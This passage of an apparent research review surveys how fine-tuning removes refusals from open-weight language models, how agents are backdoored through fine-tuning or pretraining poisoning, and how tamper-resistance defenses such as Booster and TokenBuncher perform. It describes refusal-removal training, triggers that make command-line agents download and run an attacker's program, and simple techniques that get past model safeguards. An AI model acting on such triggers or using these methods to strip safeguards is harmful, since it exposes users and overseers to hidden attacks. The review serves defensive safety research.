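The pattern is more common in small open models. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven of them harmful requests with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal. Mistral-7B showed the opposite failure. It fetched the page for 7.8% of the requests but gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge to 59.5% of them. A test that checks only the tool calls or only the text would miss one of these failures.

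Access to tools also makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests that include images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that it raised the share of harmful requests that models failed to refuse by 5.7 percentage points on average. The share for Claude Opus 4.6, the best at refusing without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

The result can also depend on when in a session the harmful request arrives. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, placed 400 harmful requests after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks. All seven models were least safe when the harmful request came first. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely 5.7% of the time with no earlier tasks and 57.8% after 20, and the safest model, a 26B Gemma, rose from 82.9% to 91.8%. Ordinary tasks in the conversation made agents more cautious, whereas fine-tuning on ordinary tasks mostly makes them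 less so. Sun and colleagues speculate that the earlier tasks bring out a more careful "agent persona". Most benchmarks test the start of a session, so they may make an agent look less safe than it is later on.

### Teaching refusal with tools

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls, but not reliably. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which involved tools. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four lost some or all of their ordinary tool use or, in one case, repeated tool-call tokens. These results come from a single run per model.

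AgentAlign trains on harmful and harmless tasks that involve tools. Its data come from "behavior chains", short sequences of abstract actions such as searching the web and then managing files.

1. A language model proposes chains that could serve a harmful purpose, and people filter them down to 240.
2. The team fills in each action with simulated tools, and a language model writes a harmful request that would need them.
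3. It also writes harmless requests from the same chains, including borderline ones such as security testing.
4. Automatic checks remove requests with the wrong intent or missing details.
5. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes refusals for the harmful requests. Mistral Large carries out the harmless ones in the simulation, and its steps become the examples to copy.

Because the harmful and harmless requests use the same tools and steps, the model has to judge each request by its purpose. The full dataset has 18,749 examples, including about 4,000 ordinary tool tasks from other sources. The table shows percentages on AgentHarm before and after training, and its last two columns cover harmless tasks that match the harmful ones.

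| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Score on harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 → 79.5 | 67.4 → 10.5 | 69.1 → 63.3 | 0.0 → 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 → 85.8 | 41.9 → 6.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 | 0.0 → 5.7 |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8 → 88.6 | 21.7 → 5.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 | 0.6 → 12.5 |

Two of the three models also got better at harmless tasks, probably because the data include many worked examples of tool use. When the team left the harmless requests out of the data, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%. After the training, adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests raised Qwen's refusals of harmful tasks to 97.2%, but it then also refused 29.0% of the harmless ones.

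A later approach trains the agent to make explicit safety checks as it works. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), replacing these checks with general thinking made the agent refuse fewer attacks hidden in its instructions or in tool results, even though it still had a tool for refusing. Its score on the harmless tasks it did not refuse also fell, from 0.61 to 0.42. This fits the evidence from reasoning models that thinking protects a model only when it has learned to think about safety.

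## What can someone build by deliberately fine-tuning a tool-using model?

With an open-weight model, an attacker can cheaply build an agent that refuses almost nothing. Building one that is also good at dangerous work is harder. When OpenAI tried this with its own model in 2025, the training improved the model's biology results, mostly by removing refusals and adding web browsing, but barely improved its hacking. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, so that the agent works normally until it meets a trigger, and some backdoors survive later training.

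### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm to see what a capable attacker could make of it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning for three kinds of training:

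- For compliance, they rewarded answers to unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0% with no loss of general ability.
- For biology, they trained the model on biology problems with a web browser, and included the compliance training.
- For cybersecurity, they gave the model a terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string.

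They measured the models' biology capabilities with four tests of their own and four from SecureBio, a nonprofit. Most of these tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. One asks directly about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model refused to answer it and scored zero, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts. The fine-tuned model still scored lower than experts at finding mistakes in procedures.

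The main comparison was with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

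Among open models, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did best in biology, but usually by a small margin. It beat DeepSeek's R1 by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests when both could browse. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. This supports their conclusion that the release added little risk, though the company was judging its own product.

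The cybersecurity training raised the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. The team also tested the models in five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, and no model finished any of them without hints.

The original model had never refused these cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Browsing helped the model make progress on only 4% of the challenges. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. They add that their training set was small and contained no real undiscovered vulnerabilities, so an attacker with better data might get further.

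### Newer open models

The comparison with o3 is out of date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models. They gave several models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached step 11, and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. The simulated network has no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

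CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber ability as comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI estimates that the best open-weight model trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models in 2025.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, also casts doubt on the idea that further training adds little hacking skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that the company credits all its gains to more reinforcement learning and new training environments. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best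 result from an open model. Z.ai has far more data and computing power than the attacker OpenAI imagined. Still, the comparison suggests that OpenAI's disappointing result reflects its use of 264 challenges more than the limits of further training.

These models also have weak safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work in the government test. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

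The institutes tested Kimi K3 as its developer released it, so their figures are a lower bound on what a fine-tuned version could do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers need to run worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning before any open-weight release.

### Why a compliant model may still be incompetent

*Jailbreak-Tuning*, a 2025 paper on fine-tuning attacks, warned that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and willing to do anything. OpenAI's compliance training produced a model that fits that description. Later work shows that this kind of fine-tuning can also damage the model.

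Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed the refusals of six models in two ways. The first was jailbreak-tuning, the method from the 2025 paper, which fine-tunes a model on mostly harmless data with a few harmful examples that contain jailbreaks. The second, without any training, edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce the internal signal that accompanies refusal.

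Each cell below gives percentages for the original, fine-tuned and edited models, in that order. The third column shows how often each model wrote a jailbreak that worked on Llama-3.1-8B within 20 tries.

| Model | Refused harmful requests | Jailbroke another model | Helped with cyberattack requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 / 24.6 / 38.7 | 47.9 / 42.7 / 65.0 | 67.7 / 97.8 / 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 / 24.9 / 9.9 | 61.5 / 62.4 / 64.9 | 98.1 / 97.7 / 98.6 |
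| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 / 50.8 / 22.4 | 54.4 / 64.6 / 60.6 | 93.0 / 93.6 / 96.3 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 81.2 / 34.8 / 70.6 | 67.5 / 49.5 / 77.5 | 80.5 / 60.1 / 81.9 |
| DeepSeek distilled Llama-8B | 45.4 / 21.7 / 26.2 | 64.6 / 35.2 / 70.4 | 92.7 / 88.1 / 94.7 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen-14B | 39.3 / 28.8 / 26.5 | 56.8 / 59.1 / 65.4 | 59.0 / 82.3 / 82.4 |

A model's refusal rate can be a poor measure of how harmful it is. Fine-tuning cut Qwen3-4B Thinking's refusals by more than half, but the fine-tuned model wrote fewer working jailbreaks and helped with fewer cyberattacks. The edited version, by contrast, still refused 70.6% of harmful requests but got better at writing jailbreaks.

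Halloran concludes that fewer refusals are "necessary but not sufficient" for harmful ability. The data support "not sufficient" better than "necessary", because the original Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4% of the harmful requests on one benchmark but helped with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests on the other. A model can therefore be useful to an attacker even when its refusals appear intact.

Fine-tuning caused general damage to the models. Their rate of factual errors in summaries rose by 41 percentage points on average, while the edited models' rate fell slightly. Scores on general tests fell by 13.4% after fine-tuning and 2.2% after editing. These results are a poor guide to what a careful attacker could achieve, because Halloran tried only one training strength and most of the training data consisted of book passages, which probably taught the models to continue text instead of following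 instructions. OpenAI's reinforcement learning, like the RL attacks in earlier studies, did much less damage.

Later fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the edited models' success at writing jailbreaks by an average of 37.5%. An attacker has no reason to do this, so it would mainly protect someone who unknowingly builds on an edited model.

The model had no tools in any of Halloran's tests. A model that describes a cyberattack convincingly may still fail to carry one out, as OpenAI's model did in the simulated networks.

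### Agents with a hidden trigger

An attacker can also build an agent for someone else to use. The user downloads a finished model with a backdoor, tests it and finds nothing wrong, because the tests don't contain the trigger.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, planted backdoors in three agent models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The agents operated a Linux system, navigated websites or shopped online. In some attacks the attacker types the trigger, and in others it is placed in the agent's environment, for example on a web page. In every test, the agents took the attacker's chosen action at least 85% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. They handled ordinary tasks about as well as agents without backdoors.

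The team then fine-tuned the attacked agents on clean data for two of the tasks, and the backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, because clean data contain no trigger, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to respond differently to one.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more active defense. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they first teach the agent a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train it to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. The paper reports 115 such experiments on Qwen3-8B agents that handled simulated banking, office and household tasks.

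The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others met different fates:

- In about 19% of runs, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action, which the team calls rerouting.
- In about 15%, the original backdoor survived in full.
- In about 10%, it survived in a weaker form.

(The paper seems to print these last three figures as counts, but they are probably percentages, since they add up to the remaining 44%.) The original backdoor never survived in full when both triggers were the same type, such as two place names.

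After the second step, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. But when the defender trained the agent to decline the planted action, the agent still reported the defender's trigger and just didn't act on it. Traces of the attacker's trigger also remained in the middle layers of one repaired model. It is unclear whether more training could reconnect the trigger to the action.

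An attacker can make this defense harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. With two to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them, though the full procedure still cleared 19 of 21. All these results come from one small model, and Huang and colleagues did not design their backdoors to resist removal, which a determined attacker would do.

### Poison in the pretraining data

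An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in an agent by poisoning its pretraining data, without touching the finished model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data, through SFT, preference training and GRPO. The backdoor made the agents download and run a program from the attacker's server.

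The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent did this at least once in 32 tries.

| Trigger | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (a company's name in a file path) | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare string that the attacker must plant | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

The ordinary trigger is more worrying because the victim's own files can supply it. The figures count an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works, so they are higher than the risk in any one session. A rate of 92.7% implies an average of at least 8% per try, and possibly much more. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

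The backdoor hardly showed after pretraining. It emerged when SFT taught the model the conversation format (92.0% for the 4B model), and later stages barely changed it. So an honest developer's own fine-tuning can bring out a backdoor that a test of the pretrained model would miss. Tests of ordinary ability also missed it, since the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones.

Success rose with model size in every setup. Hu and colleagues suggest that frontier models may be more vulnerable still, but this is an extrapolation, because their largest model is tiny by current standards. The 4B model still sometimes ran the attacker's command when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned, which is about 500,000 tokens, or roughly the length of a few novels.

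### How much does fine-tuning add?

Many agents already carry out harmful tasks without any tampering. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified models in Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow, three programs that let a model work on a computer. Each of the 2,653 tasks hides a harmful goal in a series of plausible steps, such as debugging a file. The attack success rate ranged from 20.4% for Qwen2.5-72B to 82.9% for GLM-4.6, both in Claude Code.

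The program a model runs in can matter as much as the model itself. Kimi K2 had an attack success rate of 24.6% in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw. But three of the six models that ran in both had a higher rate in Claude Code, including Kimi K2.5, at 78.3% against 50.0%. This contradicts Feng and colleagues' claim that Claude Code was consistently safer.

If a released model already completes 83% of harmful tasks, fine-tuning can add at most 17 points. That limit applies only to tasks like these, where the agent may fail to notice the harm. Fine-tuning should matter more when the attacker states the goal openly and the model would otherwise refuse. Even harmless training on web tasks raises the success rate on openly harmful requests, so deliberately harmful training probably would too. The benchmark may also overstate how often agents complete harmful tasks, because the team discarded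 candidate tasks that did not run properly with Qwen3-Coder, which probably favored tasks that agents can finish.

For computer-use agents, the most direct evidence here on deliberate tampering is about backdoors, in BadAgent's Linux and web agents and in Hu's command-line agent. OpenAI's cybersecurity model, which worked in a terminal, is the closest thing to a test of whether fine-tuning adds skill, and its gains were within the margin of error.

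### Outside the laboratory

Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. In a July 2026 pilot test, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models modified to remove their refusals. The test shows what a terrorist could download, but not that any has used such a model.

Evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits AI researcher Nathan Lambert's earlier claim that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Since then, a wave of serious software vulnerabilities, called "Black October", had come to light. Lambert largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it. The essay cites a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could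 take files from a Firefox user's computer. Lambert points out that finding such a flaw is only one step in a real attack.

None of this isolates the effect of fine-tuning. An attacker who can get past a model's safeguards with simple techniques has little reason to remove them through training, so attacks with open models may involve less fine-tuning than the laboratory work suggests.

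## Do defenses built for text chat models protect the other kinds?

In tests so far, defenses built for chat models mostly don't protect the other kinds. They failed when attackers switched to reinforcement learning (RL), and a 2026 benchmark found that most of them also fail against a determined supervised attack on an ordinary chat model. Two newer defenses, designed for RL attacks, held up in their developers' own tests, one of which used a reasoning model. There is less evidence for models that process images or use tools, and the results are more mixed.

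### What the defenses assume

A developer can defend a model before releasing it, during fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that only the first option protects open-weight models, because the other two need a provider who controls the fine-tuning.

Booster is a defense for use before release. It tries to make harmful training slow. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, set out the steps, which the developer repeats for every batch of safety training:

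1. Compute g_h, the gradient of the training loss on a batch of harmful answers. It shows how a supervised attacker would change the weights.
2. Take one small trial step as the attacker would: θ̃ = θ − ε × g_h / ‖g_h‖.
3. Compute the harmful gradient again at the trial weights, which gives g̃_h, and restore the original weights.
4. Update the model with g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h), where g_s is the gradient on the safety examples and λ sets the strength of the defense.

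The added term steers the model toward weights where the trial step barely reduces the loss on harmful answers. Suppose the trial step lowers that loss from 4.0 to 3.0. Booster is meant to shrink the drop, perhaps to 0.1, so that a real attacker would need many more steps.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) searches for weights around which the harmful loss is flat, and its update is nearly the same as Booster's. It minimizes L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), where φ ranges over all weights within a small distance of θ. Booster uses a constant λ, while Antibody recalculates it at every step.

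Booster assumes that the attacker will train on written harmful answers and that one simulated step approximates the whole attack well. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Booster and two related defenses, Vaccine and T-Vaccine, have been validated only on models that got their safety training through SFT. It is unknown whether they work after RL or preference training, which matters for reasoning models such as OpenAI's, whose safety training ends with RL.

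Antibody also acts during fine-tuning. Ordinary training averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so a few harmful ones can shift the model toward harmful behavior. Antibody weights each example, using what the model learned in safety training to give less weight to those that look harmful. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a similar method, the Bayesian data scheduler, which weights each example by an estimate of how safe it is. Like a text filter, both methods assume that harm is recognizable in the example.

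BackdoorAlign, another defense for fine-tuning services, adapts a technique used by attackers. The provider puts a secret string of random tokens in front of a few safety examples, mixes those examples into the customer's data, and later puts the same string in front of every user's request. Li and colleagues report that 11 such examples restored safety to nearly its original level. The method fails when the user controls the whole prompt, as anyone running an open model does.

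Safe LoRA repairs a model after fine-tuning, without more training. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as projecting the fine-tuned LoRA weights into a safe subspace. The method estimates that subspace from V, the difference in weights between the safety-trained chat model and its pretrained base model. If P is the matrix that projects onto the directions in V, Safe LoRA replaces a fine-tuning change ΔW with PΔW in layers where ΔW and PΔW differ a lot.

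Unlike Booster, Safe LoRA doesn't depend on how the attacker trained the model, so in principle it could also repair damage from RL. Its main weakness is that it assumes V captures safety. For a reasoning model, V would also contain whatever the developer did to teach reasoning. For the DeepSeek distilled models that started from pretrained models, V might contain very little related to safety to project onto.

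*Safety Anchor* (2026) argues that most of these approaches share a weakness. A large model can produce the same behavior with many different weight settings, so an attacker can avoid a constraint by changing the weights in a different way, and a repair can miss harmful behavior stored elsewhere in the model. The paper proposes defending the final layer, which turns activations into words.

### Do they work on chat models?

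Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses. They used nine attacks, including two kinds of benign fine-tuning and one that changes activations instead of weights. They tried 40 settings for each attack that trains the model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. They scored harm from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers.

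Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The best of the five defended models used TAR, a method that works like Booster but simulates an attack of many steps. That model's worst-case score was 0.12 below the undefended model's. But TAR had cut its general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, so the improvement isn't worth the loss.

The team then applied seven defenses itself to Llama-3-8B, its chat version and Qwen3-8B. Four of them, including Booster, changed the average score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on the two models with safety training. Two others, T-Vaccine and CTRL, left the Llama models barely able to answer the knowledge questions, and the attacks still mostly succeeded. TAR lowered the Llama chat model's average from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not help the other two models.

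These results used the settings from each defense's original paper, with a few changes, and a defense might do better with settings chosen for the model. To check this, the team tuned Booster and a simplified TAR against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuned Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and the pretrained Llama's from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, no version of either defense kept the score below 0.82.

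Booster therefore resists short attacks, roughly as designed. That could help a fine-tuning service, where the provider limits training and most customers upload mostly harmless data. It offers little protection for open weights, which an attacker can train for as long as necessary.

Hossain and colleagues did not test RL attacks, images or tools. The failures they found are a reason to expect little from these defenses in those settings, but those settings still need their own tests.

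### Older defenses under RL attacks

Feng and colleagues ran four RL algorithms against models protected by four existing defenses. Besides Booster, they tested RepNoise, which pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward random noise, and CTRAP and SEAM, which are meant to ruin the model's general ability if someone trains it on harmful answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B under GRPO, in percent. The last row is the team's own defense, TokenBuncher. The two ability columns give scores from before the attack.

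| Defense | Harmful answers before attack | Harmful answers after attack | School mathematics | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 98.4 |
| RepNoise | 1.9 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 44.4 |
| CTRAP | 0.0 | 68.7 | 60.2 | 80.0 |
| Booster | 0.0 | 57.2 | 69.0 | 75.6 |
| SEAM | 6.1 | 71.9 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| TokenBuncher | 0.0 | 0.3 | 87.6 | 96.0 |

All four older defenses stopped protecting the models within 50 training steps. Booster did best, but it still lost most of its protection. The defenses also made the models worse at mathematics and more likely to refuse harmless requests, so a developer would be accepting these drawbacks for protection that an attacker using reinforcement learning can remove in under an hour.

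The likely reason is that RL doesn't make the updates these defenses are designed to counter. Booster flattens the loss on harmful answers written by someone else, while an RL attacker reinforces answers the model already gives occasionally. The traps may have a similar problem, because RL changes a model's ordinary behavior much less than SFT does and so may never trigger them.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the older methods, since the team used default settings that visibly damaged the models. It also tested only RL attacks, so it doesn't show how much better the same protected models would have done against SFT. The direction of the result still fits earlier work. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that reversed a model's preference training and severely challenged the defenses of the time.

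Repairing the model after an RL attack looks no easier, since reversing the rewards barely lowered the attack success rate on Liu and colleagues' attacked Llama model.

### TokenBuncher: taking away the variation

An attacker can't use RL to train away a model's refusals if the model gives the same refusal every time. Feng and colleagues based a defense on this, training models to give less varied responses to harmful requests.

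Their first attempt minimized the entropy of the model's answers to a set of harmful requests. This cut harmful answers after an RL attack on the 7B model from 78.6% to 42.5%. The model gave predictable answers to the requests it was trained on, but its answers to the attacker's requests still varied somewhat. A few of those were harmful, which was enough for the attack to reinforce.

TokenBuncher uses RL instead, so the model also learns from unusual answers that it happens to write. The training works as follows:

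1. The model writes several answers to each of a large set of harmful requests. The reward for an answer is −H, where H is its average entropy per token, so more predictable answers score higher.
2. On harmless requests, the reward is the negative KL divergence from the original model, which keeps ordinary behavior as it was.
3. After a warm-up, every second step adds noise. At each position in the answer to a harmful request, the model trains toward a target that gives its preferred token a probability of 1 − λ and spreads the remaining λ at random over all other tokens.

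The loss for the noise step is

L = −(1 − λ) log p(y*) − λ Σ z_y log p(y)

where y* is the preferred token, p is the model's probability for a token, and the z_y are random shares that add up to 1 over the other tokens.

The noise matters because a model that almost always refuses can still have a harmful second choice. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "I'm" 99% of the time and "Sure" 0.8% of the time. An attacker who lowers the probability of "I'm" will soon get "Sure". If the noise spreads the last 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens, "Sure" has a probability of about one in ten million, so lowering the probability of "I'm" produces gibberish.

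An experiment without the noise step supports this explanation. With or without the noise, the defended model gave harmful answers to under 3% of requests after an ordinary RL attack. But without it, the attacked model answered 46.7% of a set of dangerous-knowledge questions correctly, against 8.0% with it. When the attacker also rewarded varied answers to undo the defense, the model gave harmful answers to 71.9% of the StrongREJECT requests without the noise and 1.6% with it. The attacker also ends up with a less capable model, as the fully protected model scored 87.6% on school mathematics before the attack and 68.8% after it.

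Across three models and four RL algorithms, fewer than 2% of answers were harmful after the attack. The protection also survived benign fine-tuning with SFT, RL and preference training. After each, a new RL attack got harmful answers to less than 1% of requests.

The weaknesses are more informative than these averages:

- The defender has to guess what the attacker will ask. When the attacker trained on requests wrapped in role-play and invented scenarios, the rate of harmful answers rose to about 14%. Adding a tenth of that data to the defense brought it back below 1%, but a real defender wouldn't have the attacker's data.
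- SFT still works against it. An attacker who first trains on written harmful answers can make the model harmful again, though its mathematics gets worse along the way. Adding SEAM made that loss steeper.
- Nothing in the reward mentions refusal. The defense makes the model repeat what it already tends to do, which is safe only if the model already refuses reliably.
- It leaves answers to harmless requests as varied as before, on purpose. It should therefore do nothing against the attack in which OpenAI trained o3-mini on ordinary questions and rewarded wrong answers.

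All the published evidence for TokenBuncher so far comes from the team that developed it. The team varied the attacker's sampling, group size and training length, but it designed both the defense and the attacks. Defenses against supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also looked strong before outsiders tested them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred at best.

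### Reward Neutralization: short refusals

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) applied a similar idea earlier, with a simpler method. It uses GRPO to reward the shortest possible refusal and penalize any explanation, even within a refusal. An attacker's scorer could reward technical detail in a long refusal, but near-identical short refusals leave no meaningful difference for it to reward.

Cao trained three models on 60 to 80 prompts for each of two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and then attacked them with 200 steps of RL. The table gives the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 10.

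| Model | Before attack | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with defense | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with defense | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.3 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B with defense | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gap is large for all three models, but Qwen's score was still rising when the test ended. There is much less evidence than for TokenBuncher. Cao used only 20 test prompts per subject, didn't measure over-refusal or ordinary ability, and didn't test an attacker who knew about the defense.

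Both models wrote nonsense in the one pair of late answers that Cao prints. The scorer may therefore have given high marks to broken text from the undefended models, which would overstate how dangerous they had become. Cao claims the defense works against any reward an attacker might choose, but the experiments used only one kind.

### Reasoning models

Feng and colleagues ran the only direct test of these RL defenses on a reasoning model. They attacked DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B with GRPO, scoring only the final answers. Without protection, the rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests rose from 37.4% to 70.0%. With TokenBuncher, the rate was 12.1% before the attack and 12.5% after it, and the model did not get worse at mathematics.

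The defense did well at stopping the attack, but the protected model was still far less safe than the protected chat models. This fits the third weakness above, since the distilled model often complied to begin with, and training it to be predictable didn't teach it to refuse everything. The TokenBuncher test also doesn't cover attackers who reward the chain of thought. In Liu and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-8B, rewarding the chain of thought worked better than scoring answers alone.

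Hossain and colleagues don't label any of their models as reasoning models. They include the Qwen3 chat models, which can write a chain of thought, but don't report whether thinking was on. Their result for Booster on Qwen3-8B therefore shows that the defense fails on a model that can reason, but perhaps not that it fails while the model is reasoning.

Results for the undefended Qwen3 models weakly suggest that reasoning might help. After malicious attacks, the 4B chat version did better than the pretrained version, with an average score of 0.76 against 0.84, while Llama's chat versions did slightly worse than their pretrained ones. At 8B, though, the two Qwen3 versions refused about equally often after the attacks (11% and 10%), and the chat version's answers were only slightly less specific and convincing.

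Methods that limit how much a model changes during training have done better. Zhu and colleagues penalized movement along a safety direction, which kept two Qwen models about as safe as before while they learned to reason. The training data were harmless, so the result is little evidence of protection against an attacker, who would leave the penalty out.

### Images, sound and tools

None of the tests of Booster, TokenBuncher or Reward Neutralization described above involved an image, a recording or a tool. Booster might fail on a VLM because it protects against training steps on written answers, and an attacker can also train the image encoder or connecting layer, which a text chat model doesn't have. TokenBuncher makes the model's answers to typed harmful requests predictable, but adding an image changes the activations and might make those answers varied again.

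The closest evidence for models that take images comes from simpler defenses. In Lee and colleagues' vision-language model, freezing the layers linked to refusals helped mostly with typed requests. Text-only safety examples did not protect LLaVA from harmful requests written inside pictures, but VLGuard's image examples did.

Weighting or filtering examples is unlikely to protect against the recordings that damaged Roh and colleagues' audio models, because those recordings contain nothing harmful to detect.

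Defenses that look for harm in the text worked poorly on models that use tools. The WildGuard filter rarely stopped Hahm and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama coding agent, and blocking unsafe queries did little to make Zhan and colleagues' search agent safer. In these cases, the harm often lies in a sequence of steps that each look ordinary.

Other text defenses provided partial protection. PING worked better for web agents than for coding agents, and training on written refusals gave a clean improvement in only three of the seven models Nawal and colleagues tested.

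A method like Safe LoRA could restore an agent's refusals but leave its harmful searches untouched, because refusing harmful requests and avoiding harmful searches seemed partly separate inside Yang and colleagues' search agent. Penalizing the harmful queries directly did work in that agent.

### Which defenses carry over

In the table below, "no test" means that none of the studies named in this comparison ran a test. The table includes results on harmless fine-tuning as well as attacks, so "held" in the third row doesn't mean that a defense would stop an attacker who controls the training.

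| Defense family | Chat model, SFT | Chat model, RL attack | Reasoning model | Images or sound | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance trained in before release (Booster and similar) | Failed, except against weak attacks | Failed | Failed on Qwen3-8B, thinking mode not stated | No test | No test |
| Uniform refusals (TokenBuncher, Reward Neutralization) | Partly: harm returns as ability falls | Held | Held in one model | No test | No test |
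| Limits on how training changes the model (penalties, frozen layers) | Held in two model families | No test | Held in two models | Partly: mostly typed requests | Held in one study |
| Added safety training, during or after fine-tuning | Partly | Failed in one model | Held, often with over-refusal | Text examples failed, image examples held | Text examples mixed, tool examples held |
| Text filters | Failed on disguised data | No test | No test | No test | Mostly failed |
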